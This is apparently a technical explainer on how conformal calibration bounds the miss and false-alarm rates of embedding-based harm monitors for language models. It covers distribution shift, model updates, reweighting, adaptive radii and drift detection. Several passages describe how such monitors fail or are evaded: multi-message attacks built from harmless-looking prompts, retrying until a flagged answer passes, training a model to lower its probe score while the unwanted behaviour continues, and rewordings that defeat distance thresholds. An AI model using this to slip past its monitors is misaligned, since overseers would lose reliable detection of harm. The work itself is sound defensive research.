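One design limits misses and the other limits false alarms, but running both does not by itself guarantee both limits for the combined system. Suppose the near-known-harm monitor has a miss rate of at most ε and a false-alarm rate of a, while the far-from-safe monitor has a false-alarm rate of at most α and a miss rate of m. Calibration does not limit a or m.

If the system alerts when either monitor does, a harmful item gets through only when both are silent, so the miss rate is still at most ε. A harmless item raises an alarm if it sets off at least one of them, so

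false-alarm rate ≤ a + α.

With a = 10% and α = 1%, the combined rate is between 10% and 11%. If the system alerts only when both monitors do, the false-alarm rate is at most α, but the miss rate can be as high as ε + m. Each rule therefore preserves only one of the two guarantees.

An operator could limit the false alarms of both monitors by calibrating both on harmless examples. To keep the total false-alarm rate within 1%, the operator could allow each monitor 0.5%. But that fixes the alert radius of the near-known-harm monitor, which may then be too small to catch a share 1 − ε of harms. The total variation distance between harmful and harmless items still limits how low the false-alarm rate can go at that detection rate, however many monitors the operator runs.

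Running both monitors and alerting on either still helps against new kinds of harm, because the far-from-safe monitor can catch an unusual attack that resembles nothing in the collection. The harms that pass both are far from every known harm and close to known safe examples. These could include a dangerous question phrased as a worried parent might ask it, or an attack spread over several messages. Zhang and colleagues describe how such an attack leads the model to unsafe behaviour through prompts that each look harmless. A monitor that embeds one message at a time may not flag any of them.

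The operator also can't multiply the two miss rates to get a combined rate unless the monitors' errors are independent. If the near-known-harm monitor misses 5% of harms and the other misses 30%, multiplying gives 1.5%. But when both use the same embedding, a harmful message that lands among safe examples is probably also far from the known harms, so the monitors tend to miss the same messages. Without evidence of independence, the operator can count only on a miss rate of 5%, and only for harms that resemble the collected ones.

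## When do future harms resemble the collected ones, and what is lost when they do not?

The bound on misses covers future harms that come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, but the match is rarely exact. Attackers try new methods, developers replace the model, and many collected examples come from testers rather than users. A small mismatch weakens the guarantee slightly, by an amount limited by the total variation distance (TV) between the two distributions.

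### The cost of a mismatch

Calibration fixes the alert zone. After that, a new harmful item falls outside the zone with some probability, which for harms like the old ones is at most ε on average. No event's probability can differ by more than TV between two distributions, so replacing the old harms with new ones can raise this probability by at most TV. For a new item that is independent of the calibration examples, therefore,

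miss rate on new harms ≤ ε + TV(old harms, new harms).

*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) proves this for split calibration. The proof uses only the bound for old harms, so it also covers the nearest-neighbour method.

The loss adds to ε, so it matters most when ε is very small, as Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) point out in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*. With 19 examples and ε = 5%, a TV of 3% raises the limit to 8%. With 999 examples and ε = 0.1%, the same TV raises the limit to 3.1%, which is 31 times what the operator asked for. Collecting more examples of the old harms would barely lower that limit.

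The bound needs only the TV between the scores, which can be far smaller than the TV between the original items. Suppose attackers start translating their English prompts into Spanish. The old and new prompts don't overlap, so the TV between the texts is 100% and a bound based on it is useless. But if a multilingual embedding places each translation close to its original, the distances and the miss rate hardly change. Feldman and colleagues suggest choosing an embedding that leaves out whatever is likely to change. For example, a drone monitor that uses only position is unaffected by a change in speed. But if speed helps separate safe flights from unsafe ones, leaving it out will cause more false alarms.

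An operator can't calculate TV in advance, because it depends on harms that haven't happened yet. But the inequality does give a lower bound on TV once the change in miss rate is known. If a fixed monitor's miss rate rises by 5 percentage points, TV must be at least 5%. The miss rate can also fall, for instance if new attackers mostly copy prompts already in the reference set. Barber and colleagues note that no method can guarantee coverage for items that bear no resemblance to the old ones, unless it makes further assumptions.

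### A kind of harm missing from the collection

Suppose that a harm mode, meaning a distinct kind of harmful item, has no examples in the collection but makes up a share π of future harms. The other future harms are like the old ones. At worst the monitor misses everything in the new mode, so

miss rate ≤ π + (1 − π)ε.

With π = 20% and ε = 5%, this is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 24%. The general bound gives 25%, because TV is at most π here.

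Feldman and colleagues use a looser bound for their monitor:

detection rate ≥ 1 − ε − [N/(N + 1)] × (2TV − TV²).

Their proof shows that this is a lower bound on detection, although the theorem is printed with the inequality sign reversed, which would make it an upper bound. With N = 25 and TV = 20%, the last term is 25/26 × 0.36, or about 35%, so the miss rate could be as high as 40%.

Barber and colleagues proved this bound, which depends on how much the data would change if the new item swapped places with a calibration example. When the two come from different distributions, the swap puts both in the wrong place, so TV counts almost twice. But the theorem doesn't require independent items, and each calibration example can come from a different distribution. Suppose harms on odd and even days differ slightly. Over a long record, a statistician could easily tell that the order isn't random,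 but a single swap would be hard to notice, so the theorem guarantees that the loss is small. If the distribution changes only once, between calibration and use, the simpler bound is better.

Feldman and colleagues tested a change in the mix of modes with simulated drones that could hit pillars in the upper or lower half of a room. They built monitors from 25 crashes with ε = 5%. Upper crashes made up 0%, 25% or 50% of the collected data, and from 0% to 100% of the test crashes. The miss rate stayed near 5% for every test mix when the collected data contained both kinds of crash. Without upper crashes in the data, it rose as they became more common in the test.

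The table shows the hardest test, in which every crash was an upper one. TV is at most half the sum of the changes in the modes' shares.

| Upper crashes in the data | TV, at most | Limit from ε + TV | Limit from ε / share | Measured miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 55% | 10% | Near 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 80% | 20% | Near 5% |
| 0% | 100% | None | None | Far above 5% |

The fourth column shows why the monitors did so much better than TV suggests. It applies the earlier rule for groups of a minimum size. If upper crashes are a quarter of the old harms, the monitor misses at most 5%/0.25, or 20%, of them on average, even if all future harms are upper crashes. So a change in how common the known modes are raises the miss rate by a limited amount if each mode made up a reasonable share of the collection. The limit doesn't help with rare modes, such as the poison requests in the earlier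 example.

### How a collection comes to differ from real use

Many collected harms come from benchmarks, which are published test sets, or from red-teamers, who attack a system at its developer's request. Examples from one source often share a template, a typical length or a list of topics, none of which has much to do with harm. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes (simple classifiers that read a model's activations) to detect malicious prompts from 18 data sets. Fomin measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. On one Llama model, AUC was 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same data sets, but 0.912 when Fomin left each test data set out of training. A separate classifier identified a prompt's data set from the activations 89% of the time.

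Distance-based monitors can have the same problem. If the reference and calibration examples come from one benchmark, their shared template shrinks the calibration distances much as near-duplicates do, and r is then too small to catch a user's attack.

Monitors can also fail when future inputs are longer than the collected ones. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks failed to generalize from short inputs to the long ones that occur in production.

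A threshold set on one benchmark can fail badly on another. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, set thresholds that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in one benchmark, but the same thresholds caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in another. Some of that drop is probably due to overfitting, because the probes were trained on the prompts in the first benchmark.

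A language model can write synthetic examples in bulk, but they reflect what the model tends to produce, and they lack any harms that its instructions leave out or that it refuses to write. Artificial examples can also be too easy to detect. For example, a threshold calibrated on the swapped answers in Sinha's test would probably have missed most of ChatGPT's errors, many of which were as close to their sources as correct answers were.

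The guarantee also depends on the labels, because it applies only to what the labeller calls harmful. If an automated judge overlooks 20% of real harms, those harms never enter the calibration set. They act like a missing mode, and with ε = 5% the real miss rate can reach 24%. Labelling harmless items as harmful raises the miss rate much less. If the judge overlooks nothing but 20% of the items it labels harmful are harmless, real harms make up 80% of the labelled items. Their miss rate is then at most 5%/0.8, or 6.25%, though the mislabelled items may enlarge r and cause false alarms. For an operator who cares mainly about misses, a judge that labels too much as harmful is therefore better than one that labels too little.

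People can also disagree about what is harmful. When there are two labellers, Feldman and colleagues suggest building an alert zone from each person's examples and checking whether it catches about 1 − ε of the other's. If both zones do, the operator can pool the examples. If not, the monitor can alert on anything in either zone, which preserves the guarantee for each person's idea of harm.

Choosing the embedding or the layer on the calibration examples also breaks exchangeability. Suppose a team calibrates each of M embeddings to a miss rate of at most ε and keeps one. Any harm the chosen monitor misses is missed by at least one of the M, so the miss rate is at most Mε. With 20 embeddings and ε = 5%, this bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. The actual increase in the miss rate is usually much smaller, since embeddings tend to miss the same items. But to guarantee 5% by this argument,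 the team would have to calibrate each embedding at 0.25%, which takes at least 399 examples.

A setting chosen using the collected examples may not be the best one for future harms. Fomin compared reading the activations at the end of the user's message with reading them just before the model's reply. The earlier position was more accurate on one held-out data set, by 71% to 29%, but the later position was more accurate on another, by 65% to 43%.

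Finally, a collection of genuine attacks goes out of date. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests from February to December 2023, after relabelling an inaccurately labelled public collection by hand. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, so TV between the early and late jailbreaks was at least about 5%. The timeline is partly simulated, because the researchers drew many of the jailbreaks according to their popularity on a website. They also assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector, and attackers who were could make it fail much faster.

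### When the model changes

A monitor that uses a model's activations can fail after the model is updated, even if the harms stay the same. The updated model turns each text into a different vector, while the reference set still holds vectors from the old model. The same thing happens when an operator replaces a separate embedding model.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* that a tiny movement of this kind is enough to ruin a safety classifier. They trained classifiers to recognize toxic comments from embeddings of length 1, then added random noise to the embeddings to simulate an update. With noise of size 0.02, AUC fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than chance. Average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, so it gave little sign of the failure.

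The paper equates noise of 0.02 with turning each embedding by about 1°, but this is a mistake. According to its formula, 0.02 is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, and the embeddings have 896 coordinates. The total length of the noise is therefore about

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6.

In so many dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to the embedding. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 0.6 to an embedding of length 1 turns it by arctan(0.6), or about 31°. The classifier failed after this large disturbance, but the experiment doesn't show that a 1° turn would also make it fail.

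The researchers also report that the AUC collapsed in a version of the test where they moved every embedding in the same direction by the same amount. This result is hard to explain, because such a move should shift all the scores almost equally and leave their ranking, and so the AUC, nearly unchanged. They also warn that real updates may move embeddings differently from their simulation.

Real updates have had milder effects on ranking. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to later models built from them. AUC never fell by more than 0.015 on any of the later models, including distilled ones, which had been trained further on a stronger model's output. In the distilled models, the cosine similarity between a prompt's old and new activations ranged from 0.79 to 0.96, a turn of 16° to 38°.

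*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found more damage, and the amount depended on the kind of update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in only 2% of tests. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, did so in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method. Probes for private information were affected most.

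A distance-based monitor can fail despite a good AUC, because its alert radius can be wrong even when its ranking is right. If a prompt's new embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.79 to its old one, the distance between them is 0.21, so a monitor with a radius of 0.20 would miss an exact copy of an attack in its reference set.

The direct remedy is to re-embed every stored example with the new model and recalculate r. The update changed the vectors but not the texts, so if the old and future texts were exchangeable before, they still are. The new model is another fixed embedding, so the nearest-neighbour theorem applies again. This requires the original texts and computing time, but no new labels. The false-alarm rate may change, so the operator should remeasure it.

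Evidence also suggests that the information a monitor needs usually survives an update. Duan found that retraining probes on the new activations recovered most of the lost performance. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that probes that represent each input by its relation to fixed anchor examples withstood quantization and fine-tuning better than ordinary probes.

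Re-embedding is not enough in at least two cases. If the developer trained the new model on the stored attacks, for example during safety training, the embedding depends on the calibration examples and the theorem no longer applies. If the harmful items are the model's own answers, the new model will write different ones, so the operator has to collect new examples. The old answers don't show how the new model misbehaves, even when they are re-embedded.

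### When alerts change what happens next

An alert usually has consequences, such as a drone changing course, a provider blocking an answer, or a user rewording a request. The monitor can therefore change the distribution of the harms it has to catch.

Feldman and colleagues had this problem when they used their alert zone to steer the drone in the obstacle experiment, where the original planner crashed in 52% of flights. They built a zone from 25 crashes with ε = 10% and compared several ways of using it, with 50 flights each. Forbidding the planner to enter the zone lowered the crash rate only to 32%. The rate fell to 14% when a backup policy took over once the planner's route entered the zone and steered toward a recorded safe flight.

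Forbidding the zone worked poorly because the zone covered places where the old planner crashed, and the new planner flew elsewhere. A planner that optimizes its route will tend to pass close to the edge of a forbidden area. If the zone leaves part of an obstacle uncovered, the route can go straight through that part, and the remaining crashes clustered at the corners of obstacles. Since the drone stayed out of the zone, the zone contained none of the new crashes and would have warned of none of them. It had been calibrated to contain at least 90% of the old crashes on average, so TV between old and new crashes was at least about 90%.

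The backup policy avoids this because the original planner flies exactly as it did during data collection until the first alert, so the calibration still applies when the monitor has to act. In a larger test with 20 sets of training data, the crash rate was roughly ε times the original 52%. This isn't guaranteed, because the drone can still crash after a correct alert. In the smaller test, the crash rate was 14%, well above the 5.2% this formula would give.

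The same can happen with language models. If a provider blocks each flagged answer and lets the model try again until one passes, every harmful answer that reaches a user is outside the alert zone. Training a model to lower its monitor's score carries a similar risk. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) notes that a fixed probe's score can fall during such training while the unwanted behaviour continues.

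Mahrous and Di Pietro studied how strong this feedback can be before guarantees fail. In their model, a system's owner retrains it until it settles, and L measures how much the data shift, in TV, when the deployed predictor changes by a given amount. If L is 1 or more, any method that guarantees coverage at the settled point in every case must sometimes give an answer that rules nothing out, which for a harm monitor would mean alerting on everything. If L is below 1, a guarantee is possible, but the amount of data needed grows with 1/(1 − L)². Compared with L = 0, that is 4 times as much data at L = 0.5 and 100 times as much at L = 0.9. L would be hard to measure for a harm monitor, but the practical advice is to calibrate on fresh examples collected after the system has settled.

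Alerts can also bias the fresh examples. If reviewers read only flagged messages, every new harm they label is one the monitor caught. With a fixed reference set and ε = 10%, the first radius catches 90% of harms. Recalibrating on those caught harms alone gives a radius that catches 90% of the 90%, or 81% of all harms. After five recalibrations the monitor catches only 0.9⁶, or 53%, though it still appears to catch 90% on each new calibration set.

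To avoid this, reviewers also have to read a random sample of the messages that raised no alert. When harm is rare, they have to read many messages to find each missed harm. In the earlier example, one message in 10,000 was harmful and the monitor missed 5% of the harmful ones, so out of a million messages, the 990,000 unflagged ones contained five missed harms. Reviewers would have to read about 198,000 messages for each one they found.

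## Can the guarantee be repaired after a shift, or against someone avoiding the monitor?

The most reliable repair after a shift is to collect new examples of harm and calibrate again. The new examples have to be a fair sample of the harms that now occur, and collecting enough of them can take months. Statisticians have therefore looked for faster ways to restore the bound, using the old examples or a few new labels.

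### Reweighting the old examples

Suppose future harms are of the same kinds as the old ones but in different proportions. The old examples still show how far each kind lies from the reference set, so the operator can keep them and give more weight to the kinds that have become common. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to do this without losing the guarantee. Each item x gets the weight

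w(x) = (density of new harms at x) / (density of old harms at x).

The operator computes this weight for every calibration harm and for the new item, then divides each weight by the total to get shares that add up to 1. The operator treats the new item's share as if it were infinitely far away. The alert radius r is the smallest distance within which the calibration harms' shares add up to at least 1 − ε. If all the weights are equal, each share is 1/(N + 1) and this is the ordinary conformal rule.

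As an invented example, suppose that two thirds of the old harms were short messages and one third were long ones, and that the proportions have now reversed. Short harms get a weight of (1/3)/(2/3) = 0.5 and long harms get (2/3)/(1/3) = 2. The operator has five calibration harms:

| Item | Distance | Weight | Share if the new item is short | Share if the new item is long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.10 | 0.5 | 8.3% | 6.7% |
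| Short | 0.15 | 0.5 | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Short | 0.20 | 0.5 | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Long | 0.35 | 2 | 33.3% | 26.7% |
| Long | 0.45 | 2 | 33.3% | 26.7% |
| New item | Infinite | 0.5 or 2 | 8.3% | 26.7% |

With ε = 40%, the shares have to reach 60%. The ordinary rule gives each item a share of one sixth, so four examples are enough and r is 0.35. With weights, the first four examples add up to 58.3% for a short new item and 46.7% for a long one. Both cases need the fifth example, so r rises to 0.45.

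Weighting also uses up data. With ε = 20%, the ordinary rule can still set r at 0.45. But for a long new item the five calibration shares add up to only 73.3%, which is less than 80%, so the monitor has to alert on every long item whatever its distance. A common rule of thumb for the number of examples that remain after weighting is

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Here it gives 5.5²/8.75, or about 3.5 examples instead of five.

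The nearest-neighbour method also works with weights. The same proof applies, because an extra neighbour can only lower the threshold, weighted or not.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighting on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, each described by five numbers. They aimed for 90% coverage and repeated the experiment 5,000 times. When they resampled the test data to create a shift, coverage with ordinary calibration was 82.2%. Weighting by the true ratio raised coverage to 90.8%.

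Nobody knows the true ratio in practice, so they also estimated it. They trained a model to tell old items from new ones and used its odds, p/(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability that an item is new. The odds equal the density ratio times a constant, which cancels when the shares are computed. Coverage with estimated weights was 91.0%. Even in five dimensions, though, a random forest gave a probability of 1 in about 2% of cases, which makes the weight infinite. The team therefore capped its probabilities at 99%.

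### What the weights need

The theorem has conditions that a harm monitor will often fail to meet. The first is that the operator knows the ratio. Barber and colleagues note that this ratio may depend on very many variables, and that coverage is correct only if the ratio is known exactly or approximated well.

The second condition is overlap, which requires that every kind of new harm had some chance of appearing among the old ones. An unseen harm mode breaks this condition. The old density there is zero, so the ratio is infinite, and the operator has no calibration examples to weight up. The formula gives the new item all the weight, so the monitor has to alert on it. This would catch the new harm, but the monitor would also have to alert on every harmless item in the unfamiliar region, since it can't distinguish them from harmful ones. If the operator caps the ratio instead, the monitor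 may miss the whole mode.

The third condition is that the link between an input and its label stays the same, so a text that was harmful before is still harmful and no others have become so. If this holds, it seems to offer a way around the lack of new harms. When the chance that a given input is harmful hasn't changed, the density ratio for harms equals the density ratio for all traffic, times a constant that cancels. The operator could then compare last month's traffic with this month's, without labelling anything. (The old harms would also have to be a fair sample of the harms in the old traffic, which examples written by red-teamers are not.)

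Harmful messages are too rare for a change in their mix to show up in overall traffic. Suppose that a million messages a month include 100 harmful ones. Last month 90 were about phishing and 10 were about poisons, and this month the numbers are reversed. In the embedding, the poison requests lie among 50,000 ordinary chemistry questions. The number of messages in that region rises from 50,010 to 50,090, so the traffic ratio there is 1.0016, but the correct weight for poison requests is 9 because they became nine times as common.

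The third condition fails in this example. It may be reasonable to assume that the harmfulness of a complete text doesn't change. But nobody can estimate densities over complete texts, so the operator has to use the embedding, which puts harmful and harmless questions in nearly the same place. The chance that a message in that place is harmful has gone up ninefold, and the operator can't detect this from unlabelled traffic.

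The standard weighted method also requires that the new distribution not depend on the calibration data, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out. Someone who avoids the alert zone breaks this condition, because the zone is built from those data.

An operator who can't estimate a ratio can fix the weights in advance, for instance by giving each example 99% of the weight of the next more recent one. Barber and colleagues proved that the loss of coverage is then limited by a weighted average of how much each old example differs from the new item, so discounting old examples helps if harms drift gradually. But the total weight can't exceed 100, however long the record is, so the smallest possible ε is about 1/101. With 90% instead of 99%, the total can't exceed 10 and the smallest ε is about 9%. The method also needs a steady supply of recent labelled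 harms.

This is easier for a monitor calibrated on harmless traffic, because nearly every new message can serve as a calibration example. For their industrial alarms, Martinez Gil and colleagues choose the weights automatically so that the p-values of past readings are spread as evenly as possible between 0 and 1, as they would be without a shift. Their bound covers false alarms but not misses.

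### When every weight is the same

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tried weighting on four models that label text as safe or unsafe. A fine-tuned DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small models with 768-dimensional embeddings. Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion parameters and 4,096-dimensional embeddings, and ShieldGemma has 9 billion parameters and 3,584-dimensional embeddings. The target was 90% coverage, where coverage is the share of prompts whose true label is among those the calibrated classifier hasn't ruled out.

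Leong estimated the ratio as Tibshirani and colleagues had, by training a logistic regression to tell old embeddings from new ones, and limited each weight to between 0.1 and 10. For Text-Moderation, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, this failed under all three kinds of shift tested. The regression separated old from new perfectly, so the estimated odds of being new were close to zero for each of the 300 calibration examples, and the lower limit raised every weight to 0.1. Because the weights were all equal, the result was almost the same as not weighting.

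With only a few hundred examples in 768 dimensions, a regression can find a boundary between two groups that don't differ. In a plane, a straight line can separate three points however you label them, unless they lie on one line. In 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can do the same for 769 points. Leong checked this by randomly splitting unshifted prompts for Text-Moderation into 300 "old" and 200 "new" ones. The regression labelled 94% of them correctly, but did no better than chance on prompts held out from its training. Even without a shift, 30% of the weights fell to the lower limit.

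The failure is also easy to overlook because, when all the weights are equal, the rule of thumb for how many examples remain gives 300 out of 300, as if nothing were wrong.

It helped to reduce the embeddings to 32 dimensions with principal component analysis before estimating the ratio. On a shift to public jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 dimensions, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, both models' weights collapsed. Leong didn't measure the gain from this reduction on the other shifts.

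Leong says these gains don't restore the guarantee. The method gave every new item a fixed weight of 1 instead of its own estimated weight, which the theorem doesn't allow. The calibration prompts were all labelled harmless and the later ones all harmful, so the experiment changed the labels along with the wording. The two groups may also have overlapped too little for any weights to fix the problem. Leong didn't measure how often the classifiers declined to choose a label. A classifier that never rules out a label has 100% coverage, so part of the gain may have come from less informative answers.

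DeBERTa's weights didn't collapse as completely, and they raised coverage on paraphrased harmful prompts from 39.5% to 78.5%. The resulting error rate of 21.5% is still more than twice the intended rate.

### Correcting the radius after each mistake

Another approach doesn't try to learn how the distribution has changed. It watches the monitor's mistakes and adjusts the radius until they occur at the intended rate. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a simple rule for this. For a harm monitor, the operator keeps a working miss rate εₜ and uses it to set the radius for the t-th harmful item. Afterwards the operator updates it:

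εₜ₊₁ = εₜ + γ(ε − mₜ),

where mₜ is 1 if the monitor missed the item and 0 if it caught it, and γ is a step size. With ε = 10% and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.45 percentage points, which enlarges the radius or leaves it unchanged. Each catch raises the rate by 0.05 points. Nine catches cancel one miss, so the working rate is steady only when the monitor misses one harm in ten.

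The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T harms, the working rate is

ε₁ + γ(Tε − number missed).

The working rate can't fall below −γ. Once it is below zero the monitor alerts on everything, so it catches the next harm and the rate goes up. If the working rate has a lower limit, the number missed has an upper limit, and rearranging gives

share missed ≤ ε + (ε₁ + γ)/(γT).

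If the working rate starts at 10%, the last term is 21/T. After 100 harms the miss rate could still be as high as 31%, but after 1,000 it is at most 12.1%. The bound holds without assuming exchangeability or anything else about where the harms come from. Gibbs and Candès state a looser bound that also limits how far the miss rate can fall below ε.

One test of the adaptive rule used forecasts of how much stock prices would move, with a target error rate of 10%. A fixed method missed this target badly for some stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive rule, the error rate over any two-year period stayed within the range that chance alone would produce.

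A monitor can still have long runs of misses while meeting its average target. If it misses 30 harms in a row during a new wave of attacks and then catches the next 270, its miss rate is 10%. A larger step size responds faster but makes the radius swing more. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) explains that the step should be proportional to how much the best working rate varies over time, but an operator usually doesn't know that variation in advance.

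A bigger problem for a harm monitor is that the rule requires every miss to be reported promptly. A stock price becomes public the next day whatever the forecast was, and a drone that crashes without an alert is hard to overlook, but a harmful message that raises no alert looks like any other message. If the operator learns only about caught harms, mₜ is always 0 and every update raises the working rate. From a start of 10%, it reaches 100% after 1,800 caught harms. By then the alert zone has shrunk to nothing, while the recorded miss rate is still zero.

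Reading a random sample of unflagged messages would uncover some of the misses, but very slowly when harm is rare. Adaptive calibration therefore works much better for harms that are obvious when they happen, such as crashes and failed tasks, than for harms that someone has to look for.

### Finding out that something has changed

Even if the operator can't correct for a shift, it helps to know that one has happened. The detector of unseen attack sources described in an earlier section does this for streams of attacks. Leong tested a more general detector that needs no labels. It measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the classifier's last 100 or 200 scores and a fixed set of earlier scores, and raises an alarm if the gap is too wide.

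Each of 800 test streams had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts from a different source. In 86.8% of the runs, the detector raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream with no change. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of about 40 prompts after the change. All 800 streams set off an alarm, so the other runs failed because an alarm came before the change or on the unchanged stream.

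Leong warns against reading too much into that figure. The earlier prompts were harmless and the later ones mostly harmful, so the detector was responding to an artificial change in the scores. The test doesn't show that it would detect a classifier becoming less accurate. The change also affected all the traffic. In a separate simulation, at least 20% of the messages had to change before the detector caught it in 80% of runs. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, all the harmful messages could change and the share of changed traffic would still be far below 20%.

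Ordinary variety in traffic can trigger it, though. When Leong replaced the uniform harmless prompts with a mixture that included general conversation, code and creative writing, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a representative mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%. This experiment used only DeBERTa and was smaller than planned, and Leong treats it as exploratory.

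A second difficulty is that false alarms accumulate when a detector runs indefinitely. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate per day will raise about four a year. Test martingales avoid this by treating the test as a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on the conformal p-value of each new item. If the new items are exchangeable with the old ones, and each is added to the comparison set after its p-value is computed, the p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the gambler cannot make money on average.

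The gambler can bet that items will look unusual by multiplying their wealth by 1.5 − p after each item. This factor averages 1 when p is spread evenly. A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 1.45, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Thirteen p-values of 0.05 in a row would turn $1 into about $125. In a fair game, the chance of ever reaching c dollars is at most 1/c. An operator who raises the alarm at $100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long the monitor runs.

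A plain martingale raises an alarm at every change, including harmless ones. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines the bets with weights like those of Tibshirani and colleagues. It adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm only when the weights can't account for the data, which happens when the inputs move outside the old range or the link between inputs and labels changes. A second martingale tracks only the inputs, which helps distinguish the two causes.

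On three data sets where the link changed, their system raised the alarm after an average of 116 to 190 observations. A method that tracked the error rate directly, with the same 1% limit on false alarms, took 537 to 803. Early versions of the paper left out a condition that its main theorem needs. Prinster and colleagues have since added it, and they say it holds in the setting they tested.

The main martingale needs labels, so using it with a harm monitor again requires learning about the harms the monitor missed. Betting only on caught harms would be misleading, because the monitor catches a harm only when its p-value is above ε, which excludes the small p-values that would reveal a shift. The input-only martingale needs no labels, but it tests whether traffic has changed, which reveals little about a few harms in a million messages.

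### Enlarging the radius for the worst case

Some changes are limited in size, such as a little noise in a camera image or a few pixels that someone alters. If no allowed change can increase an item's distance to the nearest known harm by more than Δ, the operator can raise the alert threshold from r to r + Δ.

The altered item is within r + Δ of a known harm with probability at least 1 − ε, because the original would have been within r with at least that probability and the change adds at most Δ to the distance. Only the originals have to be exchangeable with the calibration harms, and the result holds even if whoever makes the changes knows everything about the monitor.

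With Euclidean distance, Δ is the farthest that an allowed change can move the embedding. If the score also subtracts the distance to the nearest safe example, a change can increase the distance to known harmful examples and reduce the distance to safe ones, each by up to Δ, so the threshold has to rise by 2Δ.

The cost is more false alarms. The twenty invented distances from the first section show how quickly they can grow, starting from a radius of 0.45:

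| Largest change Δ | Enlarged radius | False-alarm rate | Harms certain to be caught if r stays at 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 40% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | 60% | 70% |
| 0.30 | 0.75 | 90% | 40% |

The last column is for an operator who wants to keep the original radius and know how much protection is left. A harm at distance 0.30 stays within 0.45 after any change of up to 0.15, so the operator can count the harms that are far enough inside the radius to stay there. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, developed this kind of audit for image classifiers. It requires separate examples, because the calibration examples were already used to set the threshold. The researchers found that two earlier papers had overlooked this problem, which undermined their guarantees.

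The hard part is finding Δ, since a neural network can turn a tiny change in the input into a large change in the output. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) shows that changes to images too small to see can sharply reduce the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction. Researchers have found several ways to limit the effect:

- Randomized smoothing adds random noise to the input many times and averages the scores. The average changes slowly as the input changes, which gives a bound without any analysis of the network. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) reduces the many noisy copies to one.
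- Massena and colleagues use networks built so that the output can never change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input. This gives Δ almost for free, and they applied it to image collections as large as ImageNet with hardly any extra computing time.
- Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, alter the calibration examples too. Coverage changes steadily with the strength of the alteration, so a suitable strength can keep it close to the target over a range of later attacks.
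- *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) looks for a representation of network traffic that the allowed changes don't affect at all. Then Δ is zero and the radius needn't grow. A text monitor that ignores capital letters has this property for changes of case.

These methods can take a lot of computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that one general version of robust calibration requires finding the worst case over all allowed changes for each calibration example, which is itself a difficult problem.

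### Why rewording has no small limit

For images, it makes sense to allow any change below a certain size, because small changes to the pixels leave the picture looking the same. Text has no comparable measure, because someone can change every word of a request and keep its meaning, or reverse its meaning by changing a single word.

Embeddings reduce this problem but don't remove it. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with a long sentence about funding for university grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. A radius large enough to include the harmless rewording would also include the negation.

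The measured similarity between whole paraphrases and their originals varies a great deal. In *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025), language models rewrote mathematical statements, and the similarities were about 0.62 to 0.78. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) reports similarities typically above 0.9 for paraphrases of ordinary paragraphs, with lower values when the length changed a lot. *PTEB* (2025) tested embedding models on paraphrased versions of standard tasks and found lower average scores on 18 of 20 data sets.

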